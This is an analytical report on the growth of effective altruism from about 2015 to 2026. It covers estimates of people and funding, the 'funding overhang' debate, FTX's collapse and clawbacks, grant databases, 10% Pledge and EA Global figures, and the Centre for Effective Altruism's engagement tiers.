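Estimates of growth are even less certain. Todd applied the method to the 2020 survey and found an increase of about 14 per cent, to 7,400 active people, of whom some 2,600 were highly engaged. But about as many respondents reported high engagement in 2020 as in 2019, and the growth came from a lower estimated response rate. If the number of respondents stays the same, lowering the estimated rate from 40 to 35 per cent raises the estimated total by 14 per cent. Todd's other estimates of growth ranged from 0 to 30 per cent a year, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that the number of people had not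 grown in 2020.

People also take years to become engaged. *EA Survey 2020* (Moss, 2021) found that people who had joined earlier were more engaged, though the difference levelled off among those who joined in 2015 or before. A rise in highly engaged people around 2020 may therefore partly reflect recruitment several years earlier. Moss made this point during the dispute and suggested that many apparent signs of growth resulted from earlier growth. The blogger suggested that earlier joiners might instead appear more engaged because the less engaged among them had left and dropped out of the data. Following individuals from one survey to the next could distinguish between these explanations, but according to Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, the average person can be tracked over only 1.3 surveys.

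### How interest can be flat while people and wealth grow

Flat interest is compatible with a growing movement, because people who join usually stay for more than a year. If *N* people become highly engaged each year and a share *d* of the existing *S* leave, the group's growth rate is:

growth rate = *N* / *S* − *d*

Todd guessed that about 3 per cent left each year. If a constant 300 people joined each year, a group of 2,300 would grow by 10 per cent in a year, a group of 5,000 would grow by 3 per cent, and the total would stop growing at 10,000. The number of people could therefore keep rising for decades with no increase in recruitment, although the percentage growth would fall throughout.

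Wealth can grow with even less recruitment. Moskovitz's fortune grew as Facebook's share price rose and his later company, Asana, went public. Bankman-Fried was just one recruit, who had met MacAskill at a student event in 2012. Together, Moskovitz and the FTX team account for more than $30 billion of the $36 billion increase in Todd's total after 2015.

The blogger was therefore largely right about public attention, and Todd about wealth. Neither had strong evidence about the number of effective altruists, which most likely grew moderately. Avar noted in a later Forum comment that the funds GiveWell raised more than doubled in 2021. This seemed to refute the claim of stagnation, but a few large donors supplied much of the increase, so it is as little evidence of how many effective altruists there were as the earlier plateau was.

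### The "funding overhang"

Todd concluded that the movement's money had grown faster than its number of people, and called the result a "funding overhang", meaning more money than those people could put to good use. He illustrated it with figures he described as partly made up. In his example, the movement can spend 2 per cent of its funds each year without ever running out, and its donors employ 30 per cent of its people at $100,000 each. The overhang is what remains of that 2 per cent after salaries.

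| | Funds | People | Yearly income | Salaries | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | $50 billion | 7,500 | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |

Funds grow fivefold and the number of people grows threefold, while the gap between income and salaries grows about sixfold. The gap in dollars would widen even if funds and people grew at the same rate.

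The example counts only salaries for the movement's own members. Donors can spend very large sums on bed nets and cash transfers without recruiting any effective altruists. Todd therefore saw the overhang mainly in work on the long-run future and in building the movement, and much less clearly in global health. He also stressed that unspent money is not wasted, since donors can invest it or fund people outside the movement. He thought the downside was missed projects that only people who shared the movement's outlook would do well.

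Within months, Todd said the phrase "funding overhang" was probably a mistake, because it made fundraising sound easy. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) added that it implied there was a correct amount of money, beyond which more would be useless. He argued that more money always does some good, but less as the best projects get funded. He proposed talking instead about the "bar", a threshold of cost-effectiveness like the one GiveWell uses. By his figures, GiveWell's bar was about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers around 2015, seven times in 2021 and eight times in 2022. For work on the long-run future, he guessed that the bar fell much further, from 10 units in 2015 to 2, and then rose to 3.

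Events in 2022 supported the change of wording. GiveWell (2022) reported that only months earlier it had more money than it could spend on programmes that met its standard, but that it now expected to have too little. GiveWell raised that standard during the year, which Todd attributed partly to falling markets and partly to its finding more highly effective programmes than expected.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the term in *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), which described a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money available to pay for them. When money is plentiful, more of it hardly changes how much work gets done that year, but another capable person does. Cotton-Barratt thought this was still true of work on the long-run future in 2022. Extra money remained valuable there because donors could save it for later, so its value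 now and its value over the long run needed separate names. Cotton-Barratt and Todd disagreed mostly about language, since both thought that more money was useful and that good people were scarcer.

Another commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, saw the episode as part of a pattern in which 80,000 Hours promoted a simple idea to a wide audience and later asked people to stop taking it so far, as it had with earning to give. Todd partly agreed, and thought earning to give had been the most damaging case.

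### Choosing fidelity over reach

Vaughan (2017) also used earning to give as the main example in an argument for growing more carefully, *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, which explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become sceptical of mass media. "Fidelity" means how much of an idea's detail survives when one person passes it to another. The case for earning to give depends on several qualifications, such as what else the person could do and who would otherwise take the job, but newspapers reduced it to headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

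Vaughan judged each way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can convey, in how much depth, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to the response. A heated argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long conversation does well. Vaughan also worried that people who first hear a crude version of the ideas may reject them and be harder to persuade later, so quick publicity could reduce the movement's eventual size. The Centre moved away from mass media towards books, podcasts, conferences, local groups and academic work.

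Other organisations made similar choices. According to Todd, there was a general shift around 2017 from reaching new people to helping those already interested get influential jobs. The movement's newsletter had grown quickly through Facebook advertisements, which were then discontinued. A staff member who had surveyed the newsletter's subscribers wrote, in a reply to the Forum question *What caused EA movement growth to slow down* (2019), that almost all those who took significant action, such as donating or changing career, had found the newsletter through earlier involvement in the movement.

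This explains why searches and web traffic flattened after 2017, but it explains only part of the wider slowdown. The Forum question dates the start of the slowdown to 2015 or 2016, before Vaughan's essay. Leaders had been discussing the risks of rapid growth since 2014, so the policy may be older than the essay. There were also simpler causes. Popular books by Singer and MacAskill brought unusual publicity in 2015, which made that year's growth hard to match. And early growth rates could not have lasted. If the movement had started with 100 to 200 people in 2009 and doubled every year, as the question supposed, it would have had between 102,400 and 204,800 people by 2019. Its largest Facebook group had 16,482 members that year.

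Most of the people who called the slowdown deliberate worked for the organisations responsible for growth, and nobody could observe what would have happened if those organisations had kept advertising. Todd thought the strategy had at least partly worked, because the number of committed people had kept rising, but he acknowledged that the movement might have grown faster without it. He also thought that without new arrivals, the supply of moderately interested people would run out, and the number of highly engaged people would then stop growing. By mid-2021 several groups were again putting more effort into reaching new people.

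## FTX and the funding totals after its collapse

In Todd's 2021 estimate, the founders of FTX accounted for $16.5 billion of the $46.1 billion committed to effective altruism. The loss of that money sixteen months later greatly reduced the total committed, but its effect on yearly giving was much smaller and harder to measure.

### Where the money came from

Sam Bankman-Fried set out at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it all to charity, according to the launch announcement of the FTX Future Fund (2022), a charitable fund he later financed. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which bought cryptocurrencies where they were cheap and sold them where they cost more. Two years later he started FTX, where customers paid fees to trade, according to Exame's *Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

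His wealth on paper then grew from about $9 billion in April 2021 to $16.2 billion that July, according to *Forbes* estimates cited by 80,000 Hours. Nearly all of the increase came from one private funding round, which valued FTX at $18 billion. By January 2022 investors valued the company at $32 billion.

Ugarte (2022), in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, updated Todd's table with new asset prices, using the same method. Moskovitz's fortune had fallen sharply, while the FTX money had grown. In mid-2022 *Forbes* put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, and the Forum post *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* estimates that the movement's total peaked at close to $50 billion. Nearly half of the movement's committed funds therefore depended on one young company, up from 36 per cent a year earlier.

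### How the Future Fund gave money away

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its first staff were Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They planned to give at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle give up to $1 billion. Their main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving away money on a large scale.

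The most unusual of these was "regranting", in which the fund gave outsiders budgets to spend on its behalf. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) describes how it began with 21 people and grew by April to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors proposed grants, and the staff checked them for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually deciding within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how well. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within a day, and the student went into biosecurity policy instead of joining a law firm.

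The fund also held an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and its staff found some projects themselves. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported the results after four months. The amounts are rounded, and the averages below are calculated from the rounded amounts.

| Route | Grants and investments | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
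| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Found by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| **Total** | **262** | **about $132 million** | **$504,000** |

The staff liked regranting best. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and most of the regrants went to projects the staff would not otherwise have known about. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants yet, and most of the money still went out in a few large grants. The 41 grants of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the total. Effective altruism itself received $34 million, biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million, and AI received $20 million.

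The $132 million includes investments as well as donations, such as a $1 million investment in the prediction market company Manifold Markets. It also includes $15 million for another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, so adding Longview's own grants to the total would count that money twice. By September 2022 the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, had given out $160 million, according to *Forbes*. That was less than 1 per cent of Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth.

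### Collapse and clawbacks

In November 2022 FTX's customers found they could not withdraw their money. The company had used it for investments, Alameda's debts and other spending. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

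The Future Fund's staff resigned within days of the collapse. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Its larger plans ended, including prizes, a search for new founders, and whatever remained of the $100 million or more set aside for regrantors.

Former Alameda employees commented below the letter. One recalled that the firm had made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from a price gap in Japan, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement before a group of staff left in 2018. Another commenter had warned colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, though nobody the commenter spoke to had expected large-scale fraud. Former employees disagreed about some details of the 2018 split. But some people had doubts about Bankman-Fried, who was behind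 a third of Todd's total, and no estimate of what his promise was worth accounted for those doubts.

Charities also risked losing FTX money they had already received, because the people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover, or "claw back", some of its earlier payments for creditors. The Forum post *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner who learned of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. The estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing anyone, an average of roughly $1.4 million each. Its lawyers thought the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in.

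Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, was one of the charities that repaid money. It paid the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, because the collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many in one legal structure. The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry and was satisfied that the British trustees had ring-fenced the FTX money. For most American grantees, the risk of a new claim ended in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

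Some of FTX's grants for 2022 were never paid, and charities later returned others. Funding totals that count all these grants in full overstate the 2022 peak.

### Committed funds without FTX

Removing FTX lowers Todd's 2021 total to $29.6 billion. The effect on the growth rate depends on the 2015 total and the number of years counted.

| Total in 2015 | Years counted | Growth with FTX | Growth without FTX |
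|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, Todd's guess | 5, as Todd counted | 36% | 24% |
| $10 billion, Todd's guess | 6, the actual gap | 29% | 20% |
| $7 billion, if funds grew 37% a year for 6 years | 6 | 37% | 27% |

The 27 per cent a year in the last row comes from applying Todd's published rate of 37 per cent to the full six years, which requires a 2015 total of $7 billion. That total is too low, because Todd counted 90 per cent of Moskovitz's fortune, and that share alone was $7.2 billion in 2015. The better estimate is therefore 20 to 24 per cent a year.

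Todd warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 per cent. He estimated that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as risky as Facebook shares, so they accounted for most of the risk in the movement's combined portfolio. In a talk later that year, *What does the growth of EA mean for our priorities*, he said the estimates could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

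None of this lowered the figure in the table. A fuller valuation of a pledge would multiply several terms:

expected value = market value × share pledged × chance that the owner keeps the wealth and gives it × fraction of the price left after selling

Todd discounted Giving What We Can's pledges by 80 per cent and Founders Pledge's by 75 per cent, but counted the FTX fortune at its full market value. He therefore applied the largest discounts to the safest pledges in the table, which come from thousands of separate people. If he had discounted FTX by 75 per cent as well, its row would have been $4.1 billion and the total $33.7 billion.

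The owner's attitude to risk also affects the third term. Exame recalls that Bankman-Fried said in 2022 that he would accept a coin toss that risked the end of the world, if winning would do twice as much good as losing did harm, and would keep playing. Suppose a donor stakes a whole fortune on each of ten bets, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling it each time and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all. The expected fortune at the end is 1.2^10, or 6.2 times the original, but the chance that anything is left is 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent, so a charity that budgeted for the expected value would almost certainly receive nothing.

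Giving the total twice, with and without the largest pledges of company shares, is more informative than discounting those pledges, because even a careful discount turns an all-or-nothing outcome into a single number in between. This applies to any fortune held mainly in one company, even if the company is honest.

### Did yearly giving fall after 2022?

Most estimates of total funding add up published grants. Maule (2022), in *Historical EA funding data*, combined the main funders' public records in one spreadsheet, partly for an article in *Time*. It contained $2.6 billion of grants since 2012, about 63 per cent of them for global health. Maule sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 areas of work into broader causes and left out about a fifth of its grants that did not fit, such as those for criminal justice reform.

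Rubens (2025) published an update under the same title in November, using the grant databases of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. Rubens first reported a "steady downward trend" in funding since 2022. After readers pointed to unpublished grants and missing funders, Rubens added them, concluded that the new data contradicted the decline, and withdrew the claim.

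Late and missing publication of grants distorted the totals most. Funders often publish grants months after making them, and never publish some. Readers reported that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Earlier years were more complete, so 2025 looked low. Totals taken from such a database will tend to show a recent fall even if giving is steady. Rubens corrected the 2024 and 2025 figures with totals that included unpublished grants, but had no matching totals for earlier years, so the corrected series may overstate growth.

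**Estimating a full year from part of it** makes the problem worse. Maule divided Open Philanthropy's recorded 2022 grants by 0.49, the share of grants made between January and June in earlier years. This raised the longtermist total from $42.5 million to about $87 million. Rubens doubled GiveWell's grants for the first half of 2025. A reader noted that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than Rubens's estimate, which must have been about $195 million. GiveWell went on to approve $418 million, more than twice the estimate.

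Maule and Rubens both had to correct for double counting. Maule removed Open Philanthropy's money from GiveWell's total, while Rubens removed the duplicate grants from Open Philanthropy's. Either method can work, but Rubens thought Maule had dropped every GiveWell grant with Open Philanthropy among its donors, which would also remove the other donors' share. National fundraising groups can also cause double counting, since many pass donations on to GiveWell or similar organisations.

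Inflation explains a good part of the apparent decline. Rubens converted every amount to 2025 dollars, while Maule had not adjusted for prices. One reader calculated from Rubens's original data that, in these adjusted figures, grants fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9 per cent for global health, 13 per cent for long-run risks and 23 per cent for animal welfare. American consumer prices rose by about 7 per cent over those two years. Without the adjustment, the first two falls shrink to roughly 2 and 7 per cent. The adjustment is right for measuring what the money could buy, though a charity that mostly pays researchers would do better to use an index of their wages.

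**The choice of funders** affects the totals as much as any of these factors. Rubens's first version left out Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which helps company founders give and was growing fast. Maule's figure for 2019 differs from that of 80,000 Hours partly because Maule included only documented grants, while 80,000 Hours added guesses for donors who publish nothing. A commenter on Rubens's post suspected that most of the money for effective charities comes from funders that nobody counts as part of the movement. Adding up what charities receive would avoid that problem. Maule considered this in 2022, but collecting the accounts of every relevant charity has proved too difficult.

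Category labels and multi-year grants can also make the totals misleading. One commenter on Maule's spreadsheet calculated that FTX gave $20 million to AI in 2022 and Open Philanthropy gave $1.8 million, but Open Philanthropy's database listed at least one AI grant of over $13 million only under "Longtermism". Animal welfare grants seemed to drop in 2022 partly because Open Philanthropy had recorded several large grants in 2021 that paid out over two or three years.

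*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, February 2026) introduced a website that uses a script to gather the major funders' published grants, so that nobody has to rebuild a spreadsheet by hand. Users soon found that it was missing Coefficient Giving's grants since September, which the funder's own site listed, and Foerster fixed the gap within hours. Automation removes such delays, but the site can include only the grants that funders publish.

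### Totals from the organisations themselves

Giving What We Can avoids the publication problem by surveying more than 60 organisations that raise or grant money for effective charities. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) puts the total at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $1.2 billion in 2024. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) puts it at about $2 billion in 2025. The table gives both papers' figures in millions of dollars.

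| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 650–700 | 650 | 1,000 |
| GiveWell, without Coefficient Giving's money | 200 | 240 | 490 |
| All others | 200 | 300–340 | 490 |
| **Total** | **about 1,100** | **about 1,200** | **about 2,000** |

Funding grew by about 10 per cent in 2024 and 60 per cent in 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly half of the 2025 increase and GiveWell about a third. Both memos say that these two make up about 80 per cent of the total, but the memos' own figures put the share closer to 75 per cent for 2024 and 2025. Among the others, Founders Pledge's total grew from $25 million in 2022 to $180 million in 2025.

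Giving What We Can's totals count only money that reaches a "high-impact destination", meaning a charity that an impact-focused evaluator recommends or funds. Founders Pledge moved about $300 million in 2025, of which $180 million met this test. Giving What We Can leaves out the Gates Foundation because it cannot tell how much of the foundation's giving would qualify. The 2025 total also excludes Macroscopic Ventures, which expected to give $30 million to $40 million that year, because it did not share its figure. The underlying spreadsheet is private, so outsiders cannot check how the totals were added up, as they can with Maule's or Rubens's data.

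The 60 per cent also mixes what Coefficient Giving granted with roughly what donors gave through GiveWell. The two organisations' combined grants rose only from about $1 billion to $1.3 billion. With other funders included, grants grew by about a third. That is still fast growth, and it rules out a steady decline since 2022.

These totals start in 2023, too late to show the loss of FTX's funding. The change from 2022 can be roughly estimated, because Coefficient Giving's total and other donors' gifts to GiveWell hardly changed between the two years. FTX's $130 million to $160 million disappeared, while Founders Pledge added $55 million, so giving fell by perhaps $75 million to $105 million, less than a tenth of the total. The loss mainly affected work to protect the long-run future, where FTX had concentrated its grants.

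Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized* (2022) reported that in May 2022, at the height of FTX's wealth, MacAskill imagined donors eventually giving $2 billion a year to the movement's causes. By Giving What We Can's broad count, donors reached that level in 2025 without FTX.

The memos also estimate where the money went.

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
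| Global health | 50% | 50% |
| Global catastrophic risks, including AI | 20% | 30% |
| Charities that support other charities | 10% | not listed |
| Animal welfare | 7% | 10% |
| Climate change | 6% | 5% |
| Other or unknown | 7% | 5% |

Global health still received half of a much larger total, so its funding grew from about $600 million to $1 billion. Funding for catastrophic risks seems to have grown faster, from $240 million to $600 million. But the category for charities that support other charities disappeared in 2025, and some of its grants probably moved into catastrophic risks. For Coefficient Giving alone, that category was about 20 per cent of the 2024 total, while the share for catastrophic risks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. If all the supporting charities were moved into catastrophic risks, the comparable figure for 2024 is $360 million, and funding for catastrophic risks grew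 by about two-thirds instead of 150 per cent.

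## Pledges, conferences and programmes: counts of people in effective altruism

Pledges, conference attendance and use of the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes are better evidence than funding of whether people joined, because a few large donors supplied most of the recent growth in funding. All three measures fell in 2023 or 2024 and then rose by 20 to 30 per cent in 2025. New pledges, which have the longest record of the three, were still well below their 2022 peak.

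### The 10% Pledge

The lifetime pledge figures up to 2024 come from the database of Giving What We Can (GWWC), and the 2025 figure comes from *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026).

| Year | New pledges | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 33 | 33 |
| 2010 | 37 | 70 |
| 2011 | 98 | 168 |
| 2012 | 102 | 270 |
| 2013 | 117 | 387 |
| 2014 | 399 | 786 |
| 2015 | 687 | 1,473 |
| 2016 | 979 | 2,452 |
| 2017 | 920 | 3,372 |
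| 2018 | 618 | 3,990 |
| 2019 | 533 | 4,523 |
| 2020 | 1,043 | 5,566 |
| 2021 | 1,231 | 6,797 |
| 2022 | 1,520 | 8,317 |
| 2023 | 584 | 8,901 |
| 2024 | 790 | 9,691 |
| 2025 | 1,080 | 10,771 |

The counts up to 2024 are based on pledge start dates, while the 2025 count is based on signatures. As a result, the number of pledges appears to grow by 37 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the growth at 24 per cent on a consistent basis.

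The yearly figures partly support the blogger who, in the 2021 dispute, discounted membership because it was cumulative. Between 2016 and 2019 the running total rose by 84 per cent, while annual new pledges fell by 46 per cent. New pledges then nearly doubled in 2020 and rose again in 2021 and 2022.

In 2023, the first full year after FTX's collapse, new pledges fell by 62 per cent. Giving What We Can attributed the weak growth of 2023 and 2024 partly to slower growth in the movement as a whole and partly to its own strategy, which had not focused on pledges until early 2024. After two years of recovery, new pledges in 2025 were still almost 30 per cent below their 2022 level.

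Giving What We Can set a target of about 1,500 new pledges for 2026, 40 per cent more than in 2025. The counter on its page *The 10% Pledge* rose by 579 between January and August, from 10,574 to 11,153. Its *August News* (2025) announced that membership had passed 10,000 that month. Membership had started that year at roughly 9,470, so the gain over a similar period in 2025 was about 530. The increase in new pledges in 2026 therefore seems to have been nearer 10 per cent than 40. The comparison is rough, because the dates may not match exactly and about half of the 2025 pledges came after mid-August.

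### How many people keep the pledge

Few members of Giving What We Can formally withdraw. The organisation recorded 103 ended pledges in 2023 and 2024, against 1,450 new ones. But many members stop recording their donations, or never start, and the organisation can see the giving of only about 30 per cent of its members, a little over 3,000 people.

To estimate what a pledge is worth, its researchers calculated the share of each year's pledgers who recorded any donation in each later year. For people who pledged in 2013 or afterwards, the share falls quickly and then flattens:

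share recording = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × (1 − 0.48)^*t*

Here *t* is the number of full years since the pledge. The formula gives 59 per cent in the first year, 44 per cent in the second, 36 per cent in the third and 29 per cent in the sixth. Of the 960 current members who pledged in 2016, for example, 462 recorded a donation in their first year and 258 in their eighth. The long-run floor of 28 per cent is an extrapolation from at most eleven years of data, and the later *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out faster than this.

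Recording a donation is an imperfect test of keeping the pledge, because a $50 gift is enough to pass and a member who gives a tenth of their salary without recording it fails. Giving What We Can does not require members to report their donations. Its surveys of members who record nothing found no clear sign that most of them were giving, although the organisation has anecdotal evidence that many do.

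Giving What We Can's website referred to a community of 9,840 "lifetime members". Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that readers would assume nearly all of them kept the pledge. Giving What We Can replied that the number was only a count of people who had signed. Grilo guessed that about a third of members had recorded a donation in 2024. The database shows a similar share for 2023, when 2,844 (35 per cent) of the 8,116 current members who had pledged by 2022 recorded one. Eighteen of those donors gave 22 per cent of the money. These figures exclude the few members who give more than $1 million a year on average.

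Giving What We Can now expects the average new member to donate about $100,000 before retirement, down from its 2015 estimate of £270,000. It credits itself with only about $15,000 of the $100,000, after allowing for gifts that people would have made anyway, gifts to less effective charities and the lower value of money given later.

### EA Global

The Centre for Effective Altruism has run 24 EA Global conferences since 2015 and has counted more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, according to its *10 years of EA Global*. That total includes online events, and people are counted again each time they attend.

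About 1,500 people came to the London conference in 2023 and 1,400 in 2024. In June 2025 it drew 1,596, the most at any EA Global up to then, according to EA Global (2025). The Centre's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* gives a total of 2,870 for all three conferences of 2024, but the Centre's later report on growth puts 2024 attendance at 2,294. The smaller number probably counts each person once. By that measure attendance rose by 28 per cent in 2025, to 2,943, whereas comparing 2,943 with the older figure of 2,870 would give growth of only 3 per cent.

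The Centre increased attendance without spending more on each person. According to EA Global's *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023), EA Globals in 2022 and 2023 cost $2 million to $3.6 million each, or roughly $1,500 to $2,500 a head. By 2024 the average was about $1,600 a head. Attendees covered 16 per cent of the cost that year, up from 5 per cent, and London's net cost per attendee fell again in 2025. The Centre attributes the extra attendance largely to more email outreach and to moving its East Coast conference to New York.

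The Centre says it did not change the admissions bar in 2025. But in its plans for that year, the events team said it had "adjusted" the bar to admit people with scarce skills who had not yet engaged deeply with the community. Both statements can be true if the adjustment came before 2025. Even so, attendance has become a weaker sign of commitment to the movement.

Giving What We Can runs booths at EA Global and at EAGx, a series of smaller regional conferences. People signed 151 lifetime pledges at these events in 2025, 14 per cent of the year's total, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026). The rise in pledges is therefore partly a result of larger conferences and better-run booths, so pledge counts and conference attendance are not independent evidence of growth.

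EA Global returned to New York in October 2026. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, cited attendance there as a sign that "We're on an up right now". The article gives no attendance figure.

### The Centre's tiers

Since 2025 the Centre has used a single model that combines its programmes and sorts their users into tiers by how engaged they seem. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) contains the first published results.

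| Tier | Whom it covers | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Exploring | People who take one active step, such as clicking a newsletter link | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
| 3. Actively involved | People who engage repeatedly, for example by finishing a course | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 4. Committing to impact | People starting to act substantially on the movement's principles, mostly EA Global attendees | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
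| 5. Actualizing impact | Recent users of the programmes who hold a "high-impact" job | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

The Centre had aimed for 7.5 to 10 per cent. It reported 25 per cent for each of Tiers 2 to 4, which is consistent with these rounded counts. It set no 2025 targets for Tier 1, people who have only heard of effective altruism, or Tier 6, its leaders. For 2026 it set targets of 15 per cent for Tier 1 and 10 per cent for Tiers 2 to 5.

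Only actions in the current year count, so someone who attended EA Global in 2024 and only read the newsletter in 2025 drops from Tier 4 to Tier 2. Anyone who qualifies for a higher tier also counts in the lower ones. Where the Centre does not know who its users are, as with most website visitors, it guesses how many of them it has already counted elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also published growth rates for each programme. Recalculating them from the counts gives different results in six rows.

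| Tier | Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Website visitors who view at least 3 pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | Newsletter subscribers who click a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | Forum users who log in | 11,318 | 11,419 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | Virtual event attendees | 1,230 | 2,630 | 114% | 114% |
| 2 | EA Summit attendees | 409 | 1,095 | 168% | 168% |
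| 2 | Introductory events, supported groups | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Introductory events, pilot universities | 205 | 638 | 211% | 211% |
| 3 | EAGx attendees | 2,866 | 3,238 | **13%** | 20% |
| 3 | Forum users who read 20 posts and write | 1,809 | 1,798 | **−1%** | 0% |
| 3 | Opportunities Board visitors who click 3 listings | 504 | 1,273 | 153% | 153% |
| 3 | Online course graduates | 561 | 769 | 37% | 37% |
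| 3 | Fellowship graduates, supported groups | about 650 | about 700 | **8%** | 9% |
| 3 | Fellowship graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | **108%** | 209% |
| 4 | EA Global attendees | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | Highly engaged members, supported groups | about 200 | about 275 | **38%** | 135% |
| 4 | Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | **133%** | 233% |

All six published rates are too high. In the three worst cases, the Centre seems to have reported the new count as a percentage of the old one instead of the percentage change. These mistakes should not affect the totals for the tiers, which come from separate counts of people.

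### Where the 2025 growth came from

Most of the growth came from a few programmes. These figures count some people more than once, so they are only a rough guide. Website visitors made up 63 per cent of the increase in Tier 2. The Centre redesigned the site that year, which may have led the same sort of visitor to open more pages. The tier's other measures together grew by 20 per cent, partly because the number of EA Summits, small conferences run by local groups, rose from three to nine.

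In Tier 3, half of the increase came from the Opportunities Board, a list of jobs and courses that the Centre took over in January 2025 because it would otherwise have closed. The board had 504 users in 2024, before the takeover. The tier's other measures grew by 12 per cent, which is still above the target but half the headline rate.

Tier 5 comes closest to measuring results, but it is also the least certain. The Centre takes people who used its programmes in the previous three years and uses public LinkedIn data to check whether they hold a high-impact job. A problem at its data supplier cut off this information in November 2025, so the 20 per cent growth figure is partly extrapolated from earlier months. About 30 per cent of the growth came from professionals who already had such jobs and used a programme for the first time. Li and colleagues do not claim that the programmes caused the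 other job changes. They also think the tier lags by a year or two, and guess that it grew by about 20 per cent in 2024, when participation was falling.

The missing data probably affects Tier 4 as well. The programmes listed for Tier 4 had at most 3,302 users in 2025, but the tier had about 4,900 members. Most of the other 1,600 were probably counted in Tier 4 because they qualified for Tier 5.

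### Recovery or new growth?

Li and colleagues describe the declines of 2023 and 2024 as "moderate" and give no tier counts for earlier years. Grilo pointed out that without those counts, nobody can judge how unusual a 25 per cent rise is. If participation had fallen by 10 per cent in each of those years, a 25 per cent rise would have left it just 1 per cent above its 2022 level. Much of the growth in 2025 may therefore have been recovery. Angelina Li replied that the Centre's public dashboard had some older data in a different format, but that maintaining the dashboard had been a low priority for the Centre.

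Grilo had also asked about the stock of newsletter subscribers, which had reached almost 64,000. Li said that the Centre prefers flows, such as the number who click a link in a given year, because many subscribers never open the newsletter and get nothing from it. Fewer than a quarter of subscribers clicked a link in 2025. This is a good reason, but the flows count users, whereas the survey estimates were attempts to count effective altruists. Tier 2 includes someone who opens three web pages, but the tiers omit a donor who gives a tenth of their income and uses none of the Centre's programmes.

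The Centre also chose the measures, set the targets from its own managers' forecasts and reported the results. It has an interest in good news because it wants to improve the movement's reputation. Robinson recalled that a journalist had wanted to write that effective altruism was not dead but didn't have the data to show it, and added that "now we have receipts". But the Centre published the counts that reveal its errors, and it disclosed that it had left out its grants to local groups. Including them would probably have lowered the growth rates somewhat. In January 2026 it hired a director to build up its evaluation work, with career changes and donations among the first things to measure.

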